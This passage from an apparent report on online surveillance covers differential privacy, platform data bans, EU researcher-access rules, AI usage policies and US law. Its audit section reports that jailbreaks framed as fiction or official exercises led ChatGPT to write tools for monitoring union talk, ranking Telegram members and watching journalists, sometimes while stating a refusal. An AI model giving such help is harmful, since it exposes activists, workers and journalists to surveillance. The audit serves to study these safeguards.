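Another option is to return only totals. Google Trends shows how interest in a search term changes over time, but not who searched for it. But totals can expose individuals, even in a large group, if the analyst can run more than one query. Suppose a tool reports that 37 accounts in a district posted about Friday's march. The analyst repeats the query, leaving out accounts that mention the night shift at the bus depot, and gets 36. If only one driver on that shift has an account, the analyst now knows that this driver posted about the march.

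Differential privacy protects against this trick by adding random noise to each answer. In a common version, the probability of an amount of noise x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|), where the designer chooses ε. If each person can change a total by at most one, setting ε to 0.1 gives an average error of 10 accounts. Whether or not the driver posted then changes the probability of any given answer by at most about 10%, so a single answer reveals very little about the driver. The same noise changes a total of 4,000 by only about 0.25% on average. But an analyst who could ask the same question 10,000 times, with fresh noise each time, could average the answers and reduce the error to about a tenth of an account. The tool therefore also has to limit questions or give the same answer to the same question.

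Facebook used this method in a large dataset of shared web links, which it released to approved academics in 2020. The following year it emerged that the company had mistakenly left out about half of its American users. A researcher noticed the error only because the figures didn't match another report that Facebook had published. Outsiders who receive only noisy totals have few other ways to detect such an error.

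Among the text-mining tools described so far, blocking searches for named people is only an idea. It would hinder the German groups that want to search for people the far right may attack. A tool could allow searches for people who consent, so that a threatened councillor could register her own name. Blocking names would not stop an employer from searching by description, such as for "the driver who spoke at the depot".

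All these controls except licences work only if the maker runs the tool, because someone who has downloaded the code can remove the limit, the log and the noise.

### Platform bans after Geofeedia

Platforms are better placed than toolmakers to control access because they hold the posts. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California disclosed that Twitter and Facebook had been supplying user data to surveillance companies, and that police across the country had used it to track Black Lives Matter activists. The best known of these companies was Geofeedia, whose software the Boston police used. Both platforms then announced that developers could not use their data for surveillance. Losing the data hurt Geofeedia badly, and it soon laid off about half its staff.

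A ban like this works through the agreement a developer accepts to get API access. If the developer breaks the terms, the platform can withdraw access. The platform does not need outside approval to do this, and no outsider checks whether it looks for violations.

In a December 2023 letter, the ACLU and the Brennan Center told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, that the bans did not seem to be working. They named five companies that appeared to still be using data from X or Meta's platforms: Dataminr, Babel Street, Skopenow, Media Sonar and ShadowDragon. Government documents showed that ICE had used ShadowDragon's tools as recently as August 2021 to see people's Facebook, Instagram and Twitter profiles and their Facebook and Instagram posts.

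The groups' legal argument was that a company may be deceiving users if it promises them protection and fails to provide it. X and Meta were also under FTC orders from earlier cases, and the groups said the companies might be violating them. The groups wanted the FTC to make both companies set up regular audits and enforcement. They doubted that either company had enough staff left to police the rules after large layoffs.

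The documents show that ICE received posts through a vendor, but not how the vendor got them. The vendor may have had special access that violated the platform's own policy, or it may have scraped pages that any visitor could see. Withdrawing API access doesn't stop scraping, which the platform has to detect and block, or challenge in court.

Dataminr is a clearer case because it was an official partner of X, which gave it every public post in real time and could have ended the arrangement at any time. The Intercept (2024) contrasted the partnership with X's written ban and its public stand on government surveillance. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had backed X in a Supreme Court petition, said platforms must not give such access to vendors who pass the information to police. Dataminr says it supplies news. If X accepts that description, its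 ban doesn't apply, even if police read the alerts.

### Researchers lose access too

Academics and human-rights groups used the same interfaces as Geofeedia, and many have since lost access. Twitter withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou was the lead author of a British taskforce's report on the problem. The taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers when studying subjects including misinformation and national security (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

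These closures are hard to justify because they did not shut out surveillance companies. X went on selling access through its "Pro" tier, which anyone could buy for $5,000 a month, a price that excludes small charities but not defence contractors. In a talk summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social-science institute, said that platforms had told European regulators that researchers could not be trusted with sensitive data, while regularly selling the same data to customers.

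### Vetted access in the European Union

The European Union limits platforms' control over researchers' access to their data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks". These include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights or public security. The rules for publicly visible data differ from those for data that only the platform holds.

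| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts, hashtags, view counts | Posts that users reported, internal moderation guidelines |
| Who may ask | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform is based |
| Duty to publish results free of charge | No | Yes |

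Civil-society groups can ask for public data. They qualify for non-public data only if scientific research is their main purpose, which rules out most groups that combine monitoring with campaigning or victim support. These groups could still join a university's project.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain how researchers can request non-public data from platforms. They apply through an online portal, either to the regulator in their own country or directly to the one in the country where the platform is based, which for most platforms is Ireland. The regulator in the platform's country decides within 80 working days, although it can extend the deadline, and chooses how the researchers will see the data. It may let the platform send them a copy or require them to work inside a secure system that no data can leave. The platform can ask for changes, but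 commercial interests don't automatically entitle it to refuse.

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, were among the first to apply. On 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, they requested TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected their request in February 2026. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that the application failed on five of seven criteria, including data security and independence from commercial interests. The researchers could not prove that they worked at universities because their documents were in the wrong language.

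The researchers had written the application as they would for a research grant, but it was a legal procedure for which a university needs lawyers, security staff and a data-protection officer. They don't think the standard is wrong, and write that as citizens they would be disappointed if anyone could get such data without strict safeguards. A monitoring group that takes its screenshots by hand has no legal department to help with such an application.

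Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). A Commission official said that no researcher had obtained any data by then (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In mid-September, Weller told an audience that regulators had still not approved any requests. So far nobody has obtained non-public data through the system, so it is not yet known whether it can tell a good applicant from a dangerous one.

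The right to public data is older and has led to one large penalty. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. According to *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026), investigators found that X had no process for assessing applications, and granted none, for five months after the duty took effect. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three part-time employees handled the requests, and they sometimes asked an applicant for more detail on one point and then rejected the application on another.

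Under the Commission's reasoning, which helps small groups, a platform can't refuse public data just because a researcher belongs to no institution or lives outside the EU. It also can't forbid qualified researchers to scrape public pages or require them to ask first. Researchers must still be able to keep the data secure and protect personal information. If X detects and blocks a scraper, the researcher then has to show that the project qualifies. This order seems sensible, but X can't tell a researcher's scraper from a surveillance company's until it asks.

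The published conditions require researchers to be independent of commercial interests and to disclose their funding, but they don't mention independence from governments. A criminologist funded by an interior ministry could apply to study risks to public security. If the project involved ranking protesters, the regulator or the platform would have to object on other grounds, such as that a ranked list goes beyond what the research needs.

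Telegram, the source of many collections in this field, has maintained that it has fewer than 45 million users in the EU. Services below that threshold have no duties under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit to its list of very large platforms and ChatGPT to its list of search engines (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Newly listed services have four months to comply. Researchers will then be able to apply for OpenAI's internal figures, which might include how often ChatGPT refuses requests to monitor people.

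### What AI companies forbid

AI companies set their limits in usage policies. OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits monitoring or profiling people's private or sensitive information without authorisation, and predicting that someone will commit a crime based on a profile alone. Intelligence and national-security work needs OpenAI's approval. Anthropic's September 2025 policy prohibits tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent, and identifying content for a government to censor. Anthropic can agree different terms with selected government customers.

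Both policies put few limits on content-level analysis, so a human-rights group could use either company's models to count recruitment appeals. It is less clear whether they allow person-level analysis. Tracking users' emotions over weeks or months, as ICE asked contractors to do, breaks Anthropic's rule on a plain reading. It might also break OpenAI's if feelings expressed in public posts count as "private or sensitive".

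A government can also refuse such limits. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

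American agencies can read public posts and buy commercial data without a warrant, so a contract allowing "any lawful purpose" would permit much of what Anthropic wanted to exclude. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department that February. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) describes that agreement as relying on contractual limits, including one on mass domestic surveillance, and on keeping the models in the cloud. Cloud deployment gives OpenAI some control over the software, which it would lose by handing over a copy. But the models run in classified settings, so the public has to trust OpenAI and the department to enforce the terms.

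### Accounts that OpenAI banned

AI companies can read what ordinary users ask for and close their accounts. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug code for a social-media monitoring tool. The operators intended the tool to find human-rights demonstrations and pass the results to Chinese authorities. They also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and analyse screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests. That October OpenAI reported further bans, including of a user who wanted help planning a tool to search Western social networks for political, ethnic and religious content.

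These reports show that the company enforces its rules, but not how much misuse it misses, since it publishes only the cases it found. Hussain adds that it is unclear whether automatic filters played any part. The operators had also made detection easier by describing their customers in the sales material, whereas a more careful agency would ask only for help with the code.

The ban may not have disabled the tool, which OpenAI believed ran on a version of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. Someone who runs a model on their own computers has no account for the developer to ban, and the developer can't see what they ask.

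### An audit of ChatGPT

Hussain tested how ChatGPT responds to requests about surveillance. The study used 110 prompts in seven categories, such as profiling individuals, writing monitoring software and planning camera networks. Half were plain requests and half were jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safeguards, for example by presenting the task as fiction or an official exercise. Hussain submitted each prompt through the free public website in a new session, without logging in. The study ran from 2 March to 17 May 2026, with the final set of prompts tested in May.

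One person read every answer and marked whether it gave substantive help. The reader separately marked whether it mentioned law or ethics, whether it suggested a more private alternative, and whether it stated a refusal but still supplied something harmful.

ChatGPT gave substantive help in response to 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%). When Hussain repeated the other 22 with a standard jailbreak phrase in front, 8 more succeeded. Of the 55 separate jailbreak prompts, 40 (73%) worked, and 35 of those 40 answers contained neither a warning nor an alternative. The difference between 60% and 73% is weak evidence of the effect of jailbreaks, because the two sets contained different requests, and with so few prompts it could also be due to chance.

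Some of the answers closely resemble the uses described in earlier sections. In response to a plain request, ChatGPT wrote a program that recorded the conversation in a Telegram group and ranked its most influential members. In response to another, it wrote a plan for watching journalists and activists and sending a daily briefing with recommended action on each. Given a prompt framed as science fiction, it wrote software to alert managers when people on a company's network wrote about forming a union. ChatGPT helped least often with disinformation and censorship, at 44% of requests.

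In a few cases, the model refused a request but still helped with it. When asked for a tool to suppress protest, it declined to explain how to identify dissidents, then described how such systems collect data to identify them. Four answers combined a refusal with code for a narrower version of the task. An automatic classifier that other researchers use to score harmful answers rated all four as harmless, so a company that counts refusals would probably overestimate how well its safeguards work.

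The 66% overall rate doesn't measure how often ChatGPT would help a typical person who wants to spy on someone, because Hussain developed the jailbreaks from techniques that had worked in a pilot and chose prompts to show the range of possible answers. Some of the prompts, such as a request to design a city's camera network, might come from a legitimate contractor. The scoring was yes or no, so a vague outline and a finished program could count the same. Two AI models that scored the same answers agreed with the human marks 85 to 96% of the time, which suggests the scoring was consistent but is weaker evidence that the threshold for a "yes" was right. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model its free site uses, and newer versions may behave differently.

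A human-rights researcher studying the Northern Column might ask ChatGPT, in the same words the interior ministry used, for a program that records a Telegram group and finds its leading voices. Refusing both would hurt the researcher more, since the ministry can hire a programmer. ChatGPT could help both count themes, but ask more questions before helping either of them rank people. This approach follows the distinction between content-level and person-level analysis, though a ministry could get around it with a plausible lie.

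Account-level enforcement is more likely to catch the lie, because a history of requests reveals more than a single request does. But Hussain's prompts had no account or request history attached.

### Gates on specialist tools

Hussain concedes that much of what ChatGPT supplied is already available in manuals and forums, and that a skilled surveillance engineer probably doesn't need it. Hussain didn't compare the answers with web search results, but argues that a chatbot gathers this information, fits it to the user's situation and answers follow-up questions. That would most help unskilled users, such as a manager with a grudge against the union or a state with few programmers.

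If so, vetting the users of a simple search-and-count program now achieves very little. A manager whose application Human Rights First would have rejected can ask for a similar program to be written instead. Anyone with programming skills could already download *pytopicgram*.

A chatbot can write a program to collect posts, but it can't recover comments that people deleted last year, provide every public post on X as it appears, or reproduce a commercial database of links between accounts that took years to compile. Restrictions on archives and data streams will therefore probably remain effective for longer than restrictions on code. This makes X's arrangement with Dataminr more important than whether a university requires people to fill in a form to get its classifier.

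Using a specialist supplier also creates records. Most of what outsiders know about ICE's programme became public because the agency had to advertise for a contractor. An agency whose own staff built something similar with a general model might publish no tender or contract award, and would probably skip the accuracy tests. Its software would keep a query log only if somebody chose to add one.

This is a reasonable argument for selling agencies a well-tested tool with logs and audits where an outside body can read the logs and punish abuse, since the agencies will otherwise build a worse one. In Belarus, selling such a tool would only give the security service better software. Refusing the ministry a tool would not keep it from the strike committee's posts on public Telegram channels, because Telegram's API is open to researchers and ministries alike, and neither the toolmaker nor the AI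 company controls the data.

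## Legal limits on collection, use and export

A law can bind an interior ministry directly, whether the ministry buys, downloads or writes its software. But different laws apply to a university, a charity, a police force and an intelligence service reading the same Telegram channel, and the intelligence service usually has the fewest rules to follow.

### The human-rights test

The European Convention on Human Rights protects privacy and freedom of expression in 46 countries, but a government may interfere with either right if it can justify it. Judges ask whether the measure had a legal basis, meaning a published rule clear enough for people to foresee when officials might watch them, and whether it had a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime. They also ask whether it was necessary, meaning that nothing milder would have worked, and proportionate, meaning that its benefit outweighed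 its harm. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, leads to much the same test.

Suppose a police force archives every post on the Northern Column's channels. The archive has a legal basis if a statute lets the police collect material on armed groups and limits how long they may keep it. The aim is plainly legitimate, because the group recruits fighters and boasts of attacks. Necessity is harder to show for the whole archive. Police who follow recruitment appeals need the group's posts and their dates, but not the name of everyone who commented, though an investigator looking for a particular recruiter could justify keeping some comments. Proportionality depends mostly on who can search the archive and when the police delete it. Keeping a teenager's one nervous question for ten years is much harder to justify than keeping the propaganda of the group's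 spokesman.

The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly about John Catt, the peace campaigner in the British "Extremism Database". It accepted that the police initially had reason to collect information about him, because he had attended protests organised by a group whose demonstrations sometimes turned violent. But it found no pressing need to keep the information and wanted stronger safeguards for data that reveal political opinions.

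A daily report of criticism, like the one ICE requested, would have much more trouble passing the test. A general duty to protect staff may be a legal basis for looking for threats, but few readers of such a law would expect officials to count complaints. The agency could cite protecting its employees as a legitimate aim, but not sparing itself embarrassment. The report probably fails on necessity, since a contractor can search for threats without judging whether every other post is negative. To decide where to place extra guards, the agency would need only a weekly total of hostile posts about each building. The total itself does little harm, but collecting and scoring the posts and attaching names to them is more intrusive.

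Under a Home Office code of practice, a British officer who repeatedly views one person's open profile and records its contents may need written authorisation for covert surveillance. But this applies when officers seek private information for a specific investigation or operation, so a general keyword search can run for months before it singles anyone out and the question of authorisation arises.

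The United States has never been a party to the European Convention. It has ratified the UN covenant, but the Senate declared that people cannot enforce the covenant's main articles directly in American courts. In the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Escalating Authoritarianism in the United States* (2026), seven organisations ask UN member states to press the United States to stop surveillance of civil society. They submitted the request to a review in which governments examine each other's human-rights records, but the United States had already withdrawn from the review.

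### Data protection in Europe

Human-rights treaties bind governments, so a charity that archives the Northern Column's channels cannot itself breach the Convention. Its obligations come mainly from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Bennett Moses (2021), in *Tracking Violent Extremism Online and the Challenge of Open-Source Intelligence*, explains that such laws apply to data that can identify a person, whether or not the data are secret. A public post under a real name is therefore personal data. Researchers may be able to rely on a "legitimate interest" in using it, but they must show that the use is proportionate and that nothing less intrusive would work.

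The GDPR sets stricter rules for data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or trade-union membership. Article 9 forbids processing them unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice interprets this ban broadly. In 2022 it held that the ban can cover data that reveal sensitive information only indirectly, such as a partner's name that indicates a person's sexual orientation. In 2023 it added that if sensitive and ordinary data are collected together and can't be separated at the time, the ban covers the whole set. Almost any archive of political discussion on Telegram falls within this interpretation. A classifier can also create sensitive data, for example by labelling a bus driver "supports the strike" when the driver never stated a view directly.

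One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", as the Northern Column's spokesman has done by posting in a broadcast channel. The court requires that the person clearly chose to show the data to an unlimited number of people. That choice is less obvious when someone comments in a group chat that happens to be open to anyone, and a person made no such choice if someone else copied their remark from a private conversation. Even when the exception applies, the collector needs a legal basis and must not keep more data than the purpose requires.

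EU or national law can also make an exception for scientific research, allowing researchers to use sensitive data if they take safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. Researchers may keep data for longer, and they need not notify each person if that would take disproportionate effort, which largely removes the problem of contacting 100,000 account owners.

A charity can qualify too, because the GDPR's preamble gives research a broad meaning that includes privately funded work. A charity that counts recruitment appeals by a documented method and publishes the totals has a good claim to be doing research, but it needs another justification for reporting a commenter to the police, warning a mosque about him or naming him in a campaign. National laws set different conditions. In Germany, researchers who use sensitive data without consent must show that their interest considerably outweighs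 the interests of the people concerned.

The charity might try to use the exemption for journalism instead. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that even a man who filmed police officers in a Latvian police station and posted the video on YouTube might qualify. But each country writes its own exemption, and German media law mostly reserves it for press companies and broadcasters. This helps explain why one German monitor complained of working like a journalist without being one. A separate exception for legal claims lets a group keep the evidence it needs to defend a published statement in court, but not everything it has collected.

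Copyright law also favours universities. A 2019 EU directive lets research organisations copy material they can lawfully access in order to mine it, and a website's terms cannot override that right. Other groups may do so only if the copyright owner has not opted out.

A separate directive allows police forces to process sensitive data only where strictly necessary. Intelligence services working on national security fall outside both sets of rules because the EU treaties leave that subject to member states, but they must still follow national law and the European Convention. Bennett Moses also notes that academics must comply with data-protection law, while security agencies may have broad exemptions. A charity may therefore face more scrutiny from its data-protection regulator than an intelligence service that collects far more of the same material.

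Some platforms' terms of service forbid surveillance, but Bennett Moses argues that a court might refuse to enforce such a term against a security agency on public policy grounds.

### What the EU AI Act covers

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A police force that put people on a list because a program judged their "state of mind" from their posts, as the QinetiQ researchers proposed, would probably break this rule. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts directly linked to a crime. An officer who has seen a man publish a recruitment address could still use a program to examine his other posts. An agency could also add one weak fact to a profile and argue that it no longer relies "solely" on profiling.

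Many other police systems that profile individuals count as "high-risk". Their suppliers will have to test accuracy, keep logs and allow for human oversight. A police force will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. These duties would have addressed several problems with ICE's request, which set no maximum error rate. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

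These duties mostly do not apply to content-level analysis, because it does not profile anyone. A weekly count of negative posts about the police would probably not make a system high-risk. The Act also bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, but only from biometric data such as faces and voices. Commission guidelines from February 2025 confirm that this ban does not cover sentiment analysis of ordinary text. The ban would therefore not apply to a bus company that scored its drivers' posts for anger, but the GDPR would.

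The EU AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private company supplies them. Governments can defend this by arguing that the EU has no general power over national security, but the exclusion leaves the agencies with the most sensitive uses outside the rules. If an intelligence service shares its system with police who investigate ordinary crime, the Act covers the police's use of it.

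The Act also excludes software developed and used only for scientific research, but a university's classifier loses that exclusion when a police force uses it. The general exemption for open-source software doesn't cover high-risk or banned systems. A police force that turned a program like *pytopicgram* into a system for ranking suspects could take on the supplier's duties. The researchers who published the original program would probably not have those duties, because it only collects and describes messages.

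### Export controls

An EU company may need an export licence to sell surveillance technology to a ministry outside the Union. A 2021 regulation lists the products that always require one, including spyware, devices that intercept mobile phone calls, and systems that extract and index traffic from large internet networks. A program that collects public Telegram posts is not on the list.

A wider rule covers unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", which the regulation defines as products "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by collecting or analysing data from communication systems. Text-mining software analyses such data, but a general search program isn't specially designed for surveillance. A product that links a dissident's accounts and sends alerts about new posts fits the definition much better.

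Commission guidelines from 2024 treat surveillance as "covert" when people cannot objectively expect it. People who post publicly expect readers, but not necessarily a ministry that stores and scores every post, so a tool that tracks individuals probably qualifies. The legal status of text-mining software will remain uncertain until a court or licensing authority settles the point.

The exporter of a qualifying product does not automatically need a licence, but must get one if the authorities warn that the buyer may use the product for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter whose own checks reveal such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The rule therefore depends heavily on companies investigating their own customers.

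Sales within the EU are generally not exports, so the export rule would seldom protect critics of a member state's government. Published software is exempt from the European control list and from most American export rules. Extending the controls to published code would achieve little, since a ministry could easily replace the code. Controls make more sense for a complete commercial service with its own archives and account links.

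### Public posts and the US Constitution

The Fourth Amendment protects people in the United States from unreasonable searches, and officials often need a warrant to search, but reading a public post usually doesn't count as a search. The Brennan Center's *Closing the Social Media Surveillance Loophole* (2026) traces this to *Katz v. United States* (1967), which protects people where they have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Courts have mostly held that people have no such expectation in public. Under the third-party doctrine, people also lose much of their protection for information they voluntarily share, even with one trusted friend who turns out to be a government agent.

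Some later cases, however, favour stronger privacy protection. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), several Supreme Court justices worried about technology that makes long-term tracking cheap. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court required a warrant for more than seven days of a person's mobile phone location data. In 2021 a federal appeals court struck down a programme that continuously watched Baltimore from the air.

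In a Brennan Center article, Rachel Levinson-Waldman argues that courts should apply the reasoning in *Carpenter* to automated monitoring. Software can cheaply assemble years of posts, contacts and group memberships, which may reveal more than a record of someone's movements. But she concedes that *Carpenter* relied on the fact that phones share their location automatically and people can hardly live without them. People choose to post, so her argument is weaker for a single public post than for a file that also contains deleted messages, linked accounts and purchased data. Courts have so far said little about either.

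The First Amendment also forbids officials to punish people for lawful opinions, wherever they express them. It does not protect true threats, but under *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors must show that the writer at least recklessly ignored the risk that others would take the words as a threat. This rule protects the person who posted "shame on them" about ICE, but it may not protect the person who promised to burn down an agent's house.

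In practice, the First Amendment helps most after the government has acted on a post. A person who sues over surveillance alone must prove standing, meaning a real injury that the court could remedy. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), critics of an Army programme that gathered information on civilian protesters lost because they claimed only that its existence chilled their speech. The Supreme Court required evidence of a specific harm or threat of harm. Someone whose post is one of thousands an agency counts each day would struggle to provide that evidence, and may never learn that the agency counted the post.

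The Privacy Act of 1974 limits when federal agencies can keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. But it makes an exception for records within the scope of an authorised law-enforcement activity, and ICE could invoke this exception when searching for threats. The Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents, so a student on a visa cannot rely on it.

### Visa holders and *AAUP v. Rubio*

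The most important American cases so far concern noncitizens. In March 2025 the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials over the arrest and deportation of foreign students and academics who supported the Palestinians. The trial revealed how officials had chosen these students and academics. The AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026) is one side's account, but it relies on the trial judge's findings. According to the brief, the government does not explicitly contest those findings on appeal.

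An investigative branch of ICE told its intelligence office to look through lists of suspected protesters. The largest source, with more than 5,000 names, was Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it considers anti-Israel, antisemitic or anti-American. A special team wrote reports on about 200 people. The official who reviewed the referrals approved all those he received and sent them to the State Department.

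One report concerned Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an opinion article criticising the university's response to resolutions about Israel. A State Department memo recommended revoking her visa but acknowledged that homeland-security officials had provided no evidence of antisemitic activity or support for terrorism. John Armstrong, a senior official, wrote "actions, not words" in the margin and approved the revocation.

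A private website had already selected the people, and officials searched for more material about them. None of this required a sophisticated classifier, so a law that restricted only AI would have left much of the process unaffected.

Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that the policy violated the First Amendment, because officials had targeted a viewpoint and intended to silence others who held it. He also found it arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. In January 2026 he declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also created a procedure for members of the two associations to challenge changes to their immigration status, but the appeals court suspended it. By late November both sides had finished their written arguments and were waiting for a hearing date, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's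 *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*.

The government disputes the associations' standing and says Congress has reserved deportation disputes for immigration courts. Rubio also relies on a 1952 immigration law that allows deportation if a person's presence could have serious adverse consequences for foreign policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*. The argument about immigration courts had some success in January 2026, when a different appeals court held that Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University graduate whom ICE had detained over his part in protests, had brought his claims to the wrong court.

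Other judges have ruled against the administration. In August 2026 Judge Noël Wise did so in a case brought by the *Stanford Daily*, a student newspaper (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*). According to FIRE, a free-speech organisation, her ruling struck down the legal provisions Rubio had used, which goes further than Young's ruling on how officials applied those provisions.

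People who study misinformation may need this protection themselves. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*, a visa policy targeted people for work the administration considers censorship, and officials extended it in December 2025 to permanent residents who work on disinformation. In July 2026 a judge suspended the policy while a lawsuit against it continues. But she refused for now to bar the government from using information disclosed in the lawsuit for immigration enforcement, according to internetcases, a legal blog. A foreign researcher who runs a text-mining project could therefore still worry about having come forward, even after winning in court.

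### The unions' lawsuit

Three unions representing car workers, communications workers and teachers brought a case that focuses more directly on monitoring software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, is among their lawyers. In their complaint (EFF, 2026), the unions allege that the State Department and DHS use automated tools and AI to search noncitizens' posts for views the government dislikes. They argue that the monitoring drives members out of public debate and makes it harder for the unions to represent them.

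In the *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York argued for the government that the unions had shown no real injury. The unions had offered survey results and short descriptions of anonymous members, none of whom, the government argued, faced an imminent and credible threat. The government also disputed the description of the programme, citing a March 2025 State Department cable. The cable told officers that posts might "open lines of inquiry", but allowed them to revoke a visa only on specific information that the law made the holder ineligible.

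The same document reports that the immigration service completed 12,502 individual social-media checks in the 2025 financial year, about 34 a day. That is far below the millions of people in the unions' allegation, but the two numbers don't necessarily conflict, because software could scan many accounts before officials check a few individually.

On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case, finding that the unions had standing and that his court could hear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. He has not decided whether the programme exists in the form the unions describe or whether it is unlawful. At this stage a judge generally accepts plausible allegations as true. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the government may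 have to disclose which tools it uses and what they search for.

Standing remains a serious obstacle elsewhere. In June 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected a challenge by two documentary-film groups to the rule that visa applicants must disclose their social-media accounts. The groups had not shown that winning would remedy the injuries they claimed (Bloomberg Law, *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers*, 2025).

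### Subpoenas for critics' names

Anonymous account holders have a more concrete injury to take to court when DHS demands their names. The department has often relied on a customs law that lets officials subpoena records without a judge's approval. Critics argue that Congress wrote the law for checking imports and duties, not for identifying people who post about immigration raids. The government argues that it may investigate threats to its officers and attempts to obstruct them.

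Courts seldom issue a final ruling on these arguments. In 2017 officials demanded the identity of an anonymous Twitter account that criticised the immigration service, then withdrew the demand a day after Twitter sued. In January 2026 the department withdrew subpoenas for the people behind a Pennsylvania group's accounts that reported ICE sightings, shortly after a court hearing. A withdrawal protects the people in that case but sets no precedent. It also helps only those who learn of the subpoena in time and can find a lawyer.

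The recent move from customs requests to grand jury subpoenas gives the government a stronger legal basis for demanding users' identities. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California, where many platforms are based, ordered the job-review website Glassdoor to identify anonymous reviewers in a fraud investigation. It held that a grand jury subpoena is valid unless the investigation is in bad faith. Bad faith is hard for a critic to prove without seeing the evidence, which grand juries consider in secret. Prosecutors can reasonably answer that anonymity shouldn't protect someone who threatens to kill an officer, but the rule gives little protection to a person wrongly suspected of making such a threat.

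### Proposed statutes

Levinson-Waldman wants legislation as well as better court rulings. For local and state police, the Brennan Center has drafted policies that could become model laws. At the federal level, she suggests either a law on social-media monitoring or narrower provisions that limit the use of such data in immigration decisions and domestic-terrorism investigations. An advantage of limiting use is that the limit applies to a list from a private website as well as to a classifier's output. She admits that federal reform will be difficult because the agencies have broad powers and considerable influence in Congress.

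Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) proposes that Congress enact a more specific ban. No law-enforcement agency that receives federal money could buy or use AI for sentiment analysis of whole populations' online speech, but police could still follow a suspect's public posts. To show that the issue isn't partisan, the group cites a Postal Service programme that in 2021 used AI tools to track Parler and Telegram posts, many from right-wing accounts, about protests against lockdowns.

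The proposed ban on sentiment analysis would address a clear excess, since measuring hostility is a poor way to find threats. But its effect would depend on its definitions. An agency could rename its sentiment score a "threat score", or search only for posts that mention the agency and say that this is not a whole population. The ban would also not cover the dossiers that contractors compile on people they have chosen by other means.

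DHS could object that investigators must find a suspect before they can follow the suspect's posts, and that the ban might prevent them from noticing a danger early. That would be a fair objection to a ban on every automated search, but it is weaker here because software can look for explicit threats without rating everyone's opinion of the agency. Police might also say that officers would have to read more posts themselves, which is slower and means they see more harmless remarks. Slowing the work is part of the ban's purpose, since it forces an agency to choose where to look.

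### Limits and gaps by stage

| Stage | Main limits in the EU | Main limits in the United States | Where no specific rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | GDPR for researchers, charities and companies; a separate directive for police | The Privacy Act restricts some federal files on speech | EU data-protection law does not cover national-security work; US agencies need no warrant to read public posts |
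| Analysis | GDPR on political opinions; AI Act ban on crime prediction from profiling alone; high-risk duties from December 2027 | The First Amendment, mainly once officials act against a viewpoint | The AI Act excludes national-security systems; no US statute specifically bans sentiment scoring of public posts |
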